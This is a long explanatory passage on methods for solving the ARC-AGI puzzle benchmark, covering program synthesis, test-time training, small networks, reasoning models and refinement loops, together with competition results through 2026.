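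A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet's response that writing many programs and running them to see which work *is* program synthesis. Chollet had long recommended combining program synthesis with neural networks. In his view, the networks supply a fast but inexact intuition about where to look, and running the programs supplies an exact check. Another commenter objected that if using a Python interpreter is enough to make a system partly symbolic, the claim that AI needs symbolic methods isn't very interesting. A third replied that the claim could still turn out to be false if a language model got a high score by writing the output grids directly.

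### Training a model on its own attempts

GPT-4o did not improve from one task to the next, no matter how many programs it wrote. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) describe SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts. For each task, the model writes 3,000 Python programs and makes 3,000 corrections. SOAR then trains the model on a selection of the results and repeats the process.

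Most of the programs are wrong, but SOAR can still learn from them. Suppose the right rule is to flip a grid from left to right and the model writes a program that turns it upside down. The program fails on that task, but it correctly solves a different task with the same inputs and upside-down outputs. SOAR therefore replaces the correct outputs with the ones the program produced, and trains the model to write that program when given the new input-output pairs. This works for any program that runs without errors. The 400 training tasks could provide 2.4 million such examples, although Pourcel and colleagues used at most 50 per task to reduce computation.

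They tested five models whose weights anyone can download. These are their scores on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 for the smallest model, the largest model and all five together:

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs, no extra training | 6,000 programs per model, with SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Mistral-Large-2, 123 billion parameters | 2.5% | 26.25% | 45.5% |
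| All five models together | – | – | 52% |

After training, the smallest model did better than the largest did without it. A longer search could not have matched this improvement, because the untrained small model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. The final scores reflect two rounds of training on the evaluation tasks themselves, for which SOAR had the demonstration pairs but not the test answers.

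Pourcel and colleagues emphasize that SOAR needs no hand-written grid language and no human solutions to ARC tasks. But its models had already learned Python from a great deal of human-written code, and SOAR also used 400 of Chollet's tasks for practice. The results show that a system can get much better at using knowledge it already has, which is different from starting with very little.

Others have changed the language instead of the model. Chollet and colleagues describe Eric Pang's system, which writes Python and, like DreamCoder, builds up a library of useful functions as it goes. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman started with 200 Python functions per task, picked the ten most promising and used a language model to improve them, scoring 53.6%. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he replaced the Python with plain English instructions and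 scored 79.6% on the first version of the test and 29.4% on the second. English can express some rules more briefly than Python, but no interpreter can run it, so a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes.

In 2026, systems of this kind did much better on the second version. Imbue (2026) used evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best programs so far and varies them. This raised the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on the public tasks from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 per task. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives a score of 85.28% on the same tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent that can write and run code. Some models do something similar on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that OpenAI's model writes itself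 symbolic descriptions of how the games work, because he had argued for such methods for years.

### AlexNot, a solver with no neural network

The most successful recent systems all use neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger explore how far they can get without one. Their system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs with few errors. It can therefore keep a partly correct program and improve it, whereas the simplest search would discard that program for one wrong cell. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge such as movement and counting, suggest which changes to try.

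AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, or 16 out of 120. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so running it on all 240 hidden tasks would cost less than a cent. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores in the 2025 competition, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%, and say that AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper. But those scores were on private tasks, and AlexNot's was on public tasks that its designers could read. Icecuber scored half as much on private tasks as on public ones, so AlexNot might also score lower on them.

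Better evidence comes from combining AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the hidden tasks used for Kaggle's leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03%, but that was on the private set and the leaderboard uses the semi-private set, so AlexNot may have added more or less than the 7.5-point difference. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a reason to combine the two kinds of AI rather than abandon neural networks. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, Yi-Chia Chen has since scored far higher under competition conditions, winning the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 with 91.25% on hidden tasks.

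AlexNot is still useful for judging the benchmark, because whether a task resists search depends on the search program's language as well as on the task. Icecuber scored only 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks. If AlexNot's public score is even roughly right, a symbolic program with different operations and a better search can solve several times that share.

### Why a program that fits can be wrong

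Suppose that each example output in a task keeps only the red cells of its input, and that red happens to be the most common colour in every example input. Two programs fit all the example pairs. One keeps the red cells, and the other keeps the cells of the most common colour. If the test input is mostly blue, the two programs give different answers.

In PeARL, the program for keeping the red cells is shorter than the one for keeping the most common colour. A solver that always picks the shortest program would therefore choose red, even if the puzzle-maker meant the most common colour. If PeARL had a single operation for keeping the most common colour, that program would be the shorter one.

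In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's experiment, DreamCoder found programs that fitted every example pair for 98 of the 800 tasks, but for ten of those tasks it got the test output wrong. They give the error rate as 1.25%, which is ten out of all 800 tasks. Among only the tasks with a fitting program, the rate was about 10% overall and five out of 23 for the harder evaluation tasks.

A longer search can make the problem worse. If one in a million programs is wrong but fits the pairs by accident, a search through 10⁸ programs will find about 100 such programs, and a search through 10¹² will find about a million. ARC Prize points out that accuracy keeps rising with more computing as long as something outside the search can check the answer. The demonstration pairs are only a partial check, because they can rule out a wrong program but can't confirm that a program will be right on the test input.

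Greenblatt and SOAR deal with this by taking a vote among many programs. Different programs that produce the same test output count together, much as Solomonoff's formula adds up the weights of all the rules that make the same prediction. Voting helps, but it doesn't always select the right output when a program has found it. With SOAR's five models combined, at least one program produced the right output for 57.25% of the tasks, but the vote selected it for only 52%.

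### Where the priors are

All these systems have to favour some programs over others, but they store their preferences in different places. Here are four of them, with their scores on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks:

| System | Language | What guides the search | Candidates per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | 42 hand-written functions | A fixed order and a measure of complexity | Up to 10 million | 40% |
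| DreamCoder with PeARL | 77 hand-written operations, plus learned ones | A small neural network | About 4 million | 4.5% |
| Greenblatt's system | Python | GPT-4o and hand-written prompts | About 8,000 | 50% of a sample |
| SOAR, five models | Python | Language models trained on their own attempts | 30,000 | 52% |

The systems that use language models try far fewer programs, but writing each one takes much more computation. The programming language they use has no special operations for ARC, so the knowledge that makes the search manageable has to come from the models and the prompts.

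The choice of operations also affects which tasks a system can solve. Icecuber solved 94% of the training tasks that DreamCoder solved, which isn't surprising, since many of PeARL's operations come from icecuber. GPT-4, which predicted the grids directly, solved only 37% of them, even though it solved more training tasks overall than DreamCoder. A hand-written language can also work poorly. ARGA, which describes grids as objects and the relations between them, solved only ten of the 400 evaluation tasks, compared with icecuber's 160.

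Chollet wanted to discount the knowledge a system starts with. This is at least conceivable for icecuber, because anyone can read its 42 functions and judge how much of each solution they already contain. A language model has no such list, because its starting knowledge is spread across billions of numbers learned from text and code, and some of that text and code may have been about grid puzzles.

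## Solving the tasks by training on their own examples

A neural network can solve an ARC task without writing a program, by reading the demonstration pairs and the test input as rows of digits and producing the output grid one digit at a time. This approach, called transduction, hardly worked for years. In the 2020 competition, no system based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks.

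One reason is that small errors add up. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next digit, and the probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells. A network that assigns the right colour a probability of 99% at every cell of a 9×9 grid gets the whole grid right only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it succeeds 92% of the time.

A network normally stops learning before the test. With test-time training, the solver also updates the network's weights during the test, using the examples from the task it has to answer.

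### From three pairs to 240 practice tasks

The test output is hidden, so the solver can't train on it, but it can train on the demonstration pairs, whose outputs are given. Suppose a task has three pairs, A, B and C. The solver can hide C's output and train the network to predict it from C's input and the full pairs A and B. Hiding A's output or B's output instead gives two more practice tasks. Researchers call these leave-one-out tasks.

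Three is still very few, so the solver makes altered copies. A grid has eight orientations: four rotations and a mirror image of each. Recolouring multiplies the number again. Ten colours can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, and a solver might use ten of them, including the original.

| Step | Practice tasks | What the developers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hide each pair's output in turn | 3 | All the pairs follow the same rule |
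| Rotate and reflect the grids | 3 × 8 = 24 | A rule is just as plausible sideways or in a mirror |
| Rearrange the colours in ten ways | 24 × 10 = 240 | Colours are interchangeable labels |

The 240 practice tasks contain no more evidence about the rule than the original three pairs. Everything else in them comes from the human assumptions about puzzles in the last column, which are priors in Chollet's terms.

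A task in which coloured shapes fall to the bottom of the grid shows what the second assumption does. A quarter turn clockwise produces a task in which the shapes slide to the left. The solver turns all the grids in a practice task the same way, so each task is consistent, but across the collection the shapes move in all four directions. The network therefore has to learn that shapes move to one edge, and work out which edge from each task's example pairs. The third assumption is less safe, because many ARC tasks use black as an empty background. Some developers keep black fixed and rearrange only the other nine colours.

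Practice tasks can also correct a wrong guess about the rule. Suppose a task has only the pink and yellow pairs from the 3×3 puzzle described earlier. If the solver hides the yellow output, the pink pair is the only complete example left. It fits the right rule (replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input), but it also fits a rule that always puts copies in the same five places. A network that favours the second rule will give the true yellow output a low probability. Training then changes the weights to make that output more likely, without either rule being written out.

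### The full procedure

Most systems of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. Start with a language model that has already trained on many ARC-like tasks.
2. Make practice tasks from the new task's demonstration pairs.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make the hidden outputs more probable.
4. Give the adjusted model several rotated and recoloured versions of the real test input, and reverse the changes in each answer.
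5. Submit the two answers that come up most often or that the model rates most highly.
6. Restore the original weights before starting the next task.

Adjusting every weight in a large model for every task would take too long. Developers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves a table of weights unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 128 and 128 by 4,096 contain only about a million in total. The solver can discard the thin tables after each task.

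The fifth step also assumes that orientation and colour don't matter. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how a team called the ARChitects chose its answers in the 2024 competition. Their system collected every grid that the model gave more than a certain probability, then ranked these grids by their probabilities in several orientations. Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 60% in the original orientation but 1% when the task is turned sideways, and gives another 30% both times. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.006 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the second wins. The system scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, more than twice icecuber's score.

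### Which parts of the method matter

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the method one at a time (an ablation). They used a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 80 of the public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| One set of added weights shared by all the tasks | 22 |
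| Training on each pair alone, without showing the other pairs | 18 |
| No rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Test-time training solved 24 more tasks, but only eight more without the altered copies, so two-thirds of the gain depended on assumptions the researchers supplied. Showing the network the other pairs also helped a lot, perhaps because rotated copies can contradict each other without them. If shapes fall down in one copy and slide left in another, a network given only one input can't determine which way to move them. The smaller differences are less certain, since chance alone could easily change a score by a few tasks out of 80.

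Akyürek and colleagues also found that the model needed to train on similar tasks beforehand. The method therefore adapts a model that already knows a good deal about this kind of puzzle, rather than learning a rule from three pairs alone. With a larger model, of eight billion parameters, the method solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks, as ARC Prize noted when it gave the paper second prize in 2024.

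Li and colleagues (2024) won the first prize for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They tested whether it is better to find a rule and apply it or to predict the output directly. They trained one model to write Python programs and another to produce grids, using the same synthetic puzzles and the same kind of network for both. On the public evaluation tasks, the program-writing model solved 38% and the direct-prediction model solved 43%. A combined system, which used direct prediction only when it found no program that fitted the example pairs, solved 56.75%.

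Combining the two models helped because each solved tasks that the other didn't. At least 13.75% of the tasks must have been solved only by the program-writer, and at least 18.75% only by the grid-predictor. The programs did better when a task required exact calculation or a combination of several ideas, while direct prediction did better with vaguer visual patterns. The split wasn't just luck, because models of the same type tended to solve the same tasks even when they had started from different random weights.

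This makes it harder to say that an ARC score measures one ability, because two systems with the same score, and even the same training puzzles, can be good at different things. Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with Li and colleagues' program-writer and scored 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that people in the *H-ARC* study averaged with two attempts.

### Networks that never learned language

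All these models were first trained on huge amounts of text, so they may have learned something about grid puzzles before they were trained on ARC. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with random weights and training only on ARC tasks. In 2025 several very small networks did surprisingly well this way.

Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence attracted attention with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It has two parts, an idea they took from the brain: one updates slowly and is supposed to plan, and the other updates quickly and works out details. They reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks.

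*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis published by ARC Prize in August 2025, reported that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private tasks, which was still remarkable for its size. The two-part design contributed little, since an ordinary network of the same size came within about five percentage points. A loop that feeds the network's answer back in, so that the network can improve it, mattered more. Allowing one round of improvement raised the score by 13 points.

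ARC Prize also tested how much HRM learns from other puzzles. HRM normally trains on the ARC training tasks together with the demonstration pairs of the tasks it will have to answer. When it trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs alone, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its skill came from the examples of the tasks it was solving. This looks like the few-shot learning that Chollet wanted to measure, but it is rather inflexible. When HRM answers, it receives an input grid and a learned code that identifies the task, but not the demonstration pairs, so it can't attempt a task until it has trained on it.

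The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), created by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps the loop but replaces the two-part design with a single network of seven million parameters. The network holds a draft answer and working notes, which are lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times using the question, the draft and the current notes, then uses the notes to update the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

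The loop may not be essential either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that almost matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He trained it from random weights in an hour and a half on one graphics card, at a cost of about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. An earlier version scored 27.5% for $2, according to his post *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*. Like HRM, Vakde's network learns a separate code for each puzzle and trains on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden.

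Vakde wanted to find out how little data today's methods need. He says that every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks, as Chollet intended, since the training tasks are supposed to introduce the necessary core knowledge. But the solver is also given a few hundred evaluation tasks at once and can learn from what they have in common, whereas a person in one of the human studies saw five or ten.

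*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) argues that researchers have rarely treated the tasks as pictures, although people see them that way. Its method places each grid on a larger canvas and processes it as an image. The design of an image network builds in the assumption that neighbouring cells are related, which a language model has to learn from rows of digits. Several of these networks, trained from scratch and combined, solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks.

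### One network for one puzzle

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes furthest in removing outside data. It starts from scratch on each puzzle, training a network of 76,000 parameters on that task alone. Training takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and the network gives one answer. Chollet and colleagues describe HRM and TRM, too, as networks that train from scratch on a single task's examples, but those two learn many tasks together.

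It works by compression. Storing a 10×10 grid cell by cell takes about 332 bits, because choosing one of ten colours takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Suppose a network gives the right colour a probability of 99% at every cell. With the network, recovering the grid exactly takes only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits per cell, which is about 1.5 bits in all. So if describing the network's settings takes fewer than about 330 bits, the settings and the small corrections together take fewer bits than the grid stored cell by cell. The saving is larger when several grids follow one rule, because they can all use the same settings.

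CompressARC adjusts its network to make this total as short as possible for the grids it can see, then reads off the network's prediction for the missing test output. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs, but a computer can carry it out because the method improves one network in small steps instead of searching through all possible programs. It may miss the shortest description. What counts as short also depends on the design of the network, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

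CompressARC's design contains a lot of knowledge about ARC. Liao and Gu built the network to treat all colours alike and all orientations alike, so it doesn't need rotated and recoloured copies to learn this. They also included layers that pass information along rows, columns and diagonals, which helps it draw lines and fill areas. CompressARC is therefore good evidence that a system can solve some of the tasks without training on other puzzles, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human assumptions.

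CompressARC solved about 34% of ARC-AGI-1's training tasks, 20% of its public evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Icecuber also did better on the training tasks, but its developer had studied them and written functions to match. CompressARC did not carry anything it learned from one task to another, so most of the gap between its two ARC-AGI-1 scores is probably due to the evaluation tasks being harder, although Liao and Gu could also look at the training tasks while designing the network.

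### The offline competition, 2025

ARC Prize's Kaggle competitions limit how much computing a solver can use. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, each entry runs offline on four modest graphics cards and has at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. These limits rule out the largest commercial models and favour methods that do most of their learning in advance.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24.03% on the private tasks at about $0.20 per task. NVIDIA explains that letting a language model reason at length about each puzzle during the contest would have taken too long, so the pair did the heavy reasoning beforehand. They used large models to break existing puzzles down into concepts and invent new ones in stages. They then trained a model of four billion parameters on the results and adapted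 it to each hidden task with test-time training. ARC Prize (2025) adds that the final entry also included components based on TRM.

Nguyen and Trinh put NVARC's training data at 3.26 million examples, including the altered copies. Other teams took a similar approach with a smaller model. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a network with about 200 million parameters, trained on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. Some of these were made with cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change step by step according to their neighbours. Training on this many examples is far from learning a skill from a few. Whether it defeats the purpose of the test depends on how closely the synthetic tasks resemble the hidden ones.

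The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, after replacing their 2024 model with a masked diffusion model. This kind of model starts with every cell of the output blank and fills in cells in any order, whereas a standard language model writes a grid from the top left to the bottom right and can't go back to correct an early cell. The ARChitects also found a way for the model to revise its guesses, and changed how it represents position so that it works with rows and columns. The method needs the size of the output grid before it starts.

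### More puzzles or better reasoning

Nguyen and Trinh entered the 2026 competition and tried to find out what would improve on NVARC. They ran 189 tests on the 120 semi-private tasks. The NVARC model that Sorokin and Puget had released averaged 28.96%, and scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about two points.

This average is a better baseline for judging how much AlexNot, the solver with no neural network, added to NVARC. Together they scored 31.53% on the same tasks, about 2.6 points above the average, which is not much more than the normal variation between runs. Case and Danger may still be right that the combination is better than either part alone, but a single run isn't enough to show it.

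Nguyen and Trinh also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules, and took unusual care to avoid tasks whose examples fit more than one rule. They kept a task only if its input-output pairs were inconsistent with the rules most similar to the intended one. They also discarded any task that could be solved by one of 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration output or swapping one colour for another.

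The synthetic tasks didn't raise the score. More training on 1,920 real ARC tasks lifted NVARC's average to 31.72%, and better use of the four graphics cards lifted it to 33.06%, but a version trained on the real tasks and all the synthetic ones scored 28.61%. NVARC may have already learned what it could from millions of invented puzzles, or the new puzzles, though their rules were well defined, may not have been enough like Chollet's. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of the synthetic puzzles' pairs, compared with 69.8% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set.

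Nguyen and Trinh did much better when they replaced the grid-predicting model with open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. These are the best scores they obtained under the competition's limits:

| Model | How it approaches a task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | Trains on the task's pairs, then predicts the grid | 34.86% |
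| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons in text, then writes and checks a program | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion parameters | Reasons in text, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |

The second model began at 26.81%, below NVARC. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on 1,036 of its own solutions that had reached the right answer, but most of the improvement came from how they ran it. For example, they had it make a long first attempt at every test input before it began a second attempt at any. ARC Prize had measured the original model at about 42% with no time limit, so much of their work was fitting an existing ability into 12 hours. Limited memory restricted how much the third model could work on at once, so they freed space by removing many of its less useful parts.

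### The 2026 winner

The contest that ended in late 2026 was the last for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks and offered $700,000 in prizes. No entry had come close in 2025, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. That is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 tasks, because the competition gives partial credit for tasks with more than one test input. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate contest on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

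The increase from 24.03% to 91.25% took one year, and every winning system still ran offline, so a high score no longer requires a company's largest model or an expensive data centre. It is unclear whether test-time training was responsible. Faisal mentions symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation when discussing the year's results generally, but doesn't describe Chen's system. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that better open-weight reasoning models account for at least some of the progress, since switching to one improved their score more than any change they made to NVARC.

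Small networks improved as well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. That is slightly above the best result Nguyen and Trinh got from NVARC, a model about 50 times its size that started from a pretrained language model. Training from scratch means the small model began with random weights, though it could still have trained on millions of synthetic puzzles.

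## How reasoning models came to solve the grid puzzles

The open-weight models that helped Nguyen and Trinh most are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Earlier language models answered immediately and were very bad at ARC. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts GPT-3 at 0% on the first version of the test, GPT-4 near 0% and GPT-4o at 5%, all far below Icecuber's score.

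A language model writes one token (a digit, a short word or a piece of a longer word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it has to answer at once, it must fill in the top left cell of the output before it has written anything about the rule. A reasoning model can work through the puzzle in writing first, trying out and rejecting several rules before it fills in any cells.

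OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to good answers. It solved at most 32% of the ARC tasks, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

The same model can solve many more tasks when it does extra work before answering. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Answering in one shot, the model solved 15.5% of them at $0.002 each. Splitting the work between calls that explored a task and calls that defined a solution raised this to 57.5%, at $0.25 each. Letting the model go back and explore again raised it to 67.25%, at $0.62 each, about 310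 times the cost of answering in one shot.

### The o3 result of December 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and ARC Prize published its tests of a preview version. OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test o3 at two settings, which differed in how many times the model worked through each task.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
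| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so o3 didn't reason longer per sample in the larger run. It made about 171 times as many attempts, which roughly halved its error rate on the semi-private tasks, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the 400 tasks in Chollet's public training set. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those tasks for training, and competitors use them too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't determine how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

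Comparing o3's 75.7% with GPT-4o's 5% overstates the advance. Greenblatt had already reached 43% on the semi-private tasks by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs, and ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set. o3 was the first general-purpose model to do this well without a special system built around it.

### Search, or one long answer

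Chollet thought o3 could combine what it had learned in ways its predecessors could not. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a question, it applies the program that fits best, but it can't combine several programs into a new one. He suggested that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought, each in effect a program written in plain language. A second model presumably judged which chains were promising, somewhat as AlphaZero evaluates sequences of moves in chess. Such a search would explain why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

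He acknowledged that this was speculation. He also saw two differences between o3 and the kind of program search he had long recommended. First, no interpreter can test a chain of thought by running it, so another model has to evaluate it and may do so poorly on unfamiliar problems. Second, he believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by people, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

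Others doubted that o3 contained any separate search. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o1 as simply a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as a continuation of that approach. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that both could be single language models writing one long answer. On this account, the model learned during training to backtrack as it writes. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result "a very impressive leap in performance", but *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* reports that he was cautious because he did not know more about how the models worked.

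Later models lend some support to McAleese and Lambert. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which the open-weight model QwQ 32B writes that each input row might appear three times in the output, then writes "Wait" and looks at the third row. So one model can propose a rule and question it within a single stretch of text. This doesn't settle how o3 worked. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since a model that writes down a guess, rejects it and tries another is in some sense searching.

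The disagreement matters more for Chollet's theory of what AI needs than for interpreting the score. On either account, o3's weights stay fixed while it works on a puzzle, and whatever it learns about the rule is in the text it has written. We can't tell from either account how much of a successful chain of thought is new rather than recalled from training.

### The fall on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet wrote in December 2024 that o3 was arguably approaching human-level performance on ARC, but he expected it to score below 30% on the upcoming second version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power. The reasoning models of 2025 at first scored far below 30%. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the released o3 at 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the smaller o4-mini at 6.1%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9%.

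The new tasks relied on the same core knowledge, so whatever o3 had acquired was less general than its first scores suggested. Some of the fall came from how ARC Prize chose the tasks, and some of the rest may have come from errors compounding over several steps. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time will solve 75% of one-step puzzles but only 24% of five-step puzzles.

The same arithmetic could explain why scores later rose so fast. If the model's chance of getting each step right rises from 75% to 95%, its success rate on five-step puzzles more than triples, to 77%. At 99% per step, it solves 95% of them. Real puzzles don't divide neatly into steps, but longer reasoning does help more on the harder set, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that switching this model from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its score from 84% to 89% on ARC-AGI-1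 and from 46% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The climb to 95%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 10% to over 90% in little more than a year. In late 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, but the company Poetiq scored higher by building software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that took the lead in February 2026 by combining models from three companies. Single models overtook it within weeks. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2* reports a score of 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored above 90%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

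| Result from | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3, released version | 6.5% | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
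| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

On ARC Prize's results page in late November 2026, the best models from OpenAI's competitors were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 94.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 93.8%. The semi-private set has only 120 tasks, so the two-point gap between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 is between two and three puzzles.

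ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June. Nine later entries on the page, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have the same score, and none is higher. The set has 100 tasks, and a model that solves one of a task's two test inputs gets half the credit, so a score of 98.5% means losing credit for one and a half tasks. Ten entries are unlikely to have the same score by chance. They probably fail on the same one or two puzzles, which may have a flaw or a second reasonable answer.

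Some public ARC-AGI-2 tasks remained unsolved for much longer than others. In one, a person might see small spaceships with coloured particles near their exhausts. The rule removes the particles from inside each ship and lines them up in front of its nose. In early 2026, Land's system failed all 29 of its attempts at this task. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed it at all three of its reasoning settings.

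### Propose, check and revise

Much of the progress in late 2025 came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops. A loop of this kind runs as follows:

1. A model proposes a rule, either as a program or as instructions in English.
2. The software applies the rule to the input of each demonstration pair.
3. It compares the results with the correct outputs and notes which cells are wrong.
4. The model sees the mistakes and revises the rule.
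5. When the rule reproduces every pair, or the budget runs out, the software applies the best version to the test input.

Greenblatt had done one round of this with GPT-4o. Berman's later system does it with instructions written in English. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) explains that the system scores each set of instructions by how many demonstration outputs it reproduces, or what fraction of their cells. The system then revises the best sets, first separately and then together.

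Poetiq's loop, which uses code, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the loop reached 75% with GPT-5.2, without training the model for the purpose. Poetiq reported this result itself, and ARC Prize had not yet tested the combination on the semi-private tasks.

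One observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC, and ARC Prize described the loops of 2025 as tied to particular domains. A loop needs a way to check whether its proposals are improving, and the demonstration pairs in every ARC task provide one. Programmers can similarly run tests, but someone choosing a career or interpreting a poem has no comparable check. A loop's score on ARC is therefore good evidence of how well it would handle problems with a built-in check, but much weaker evidence of how well it would handle others.

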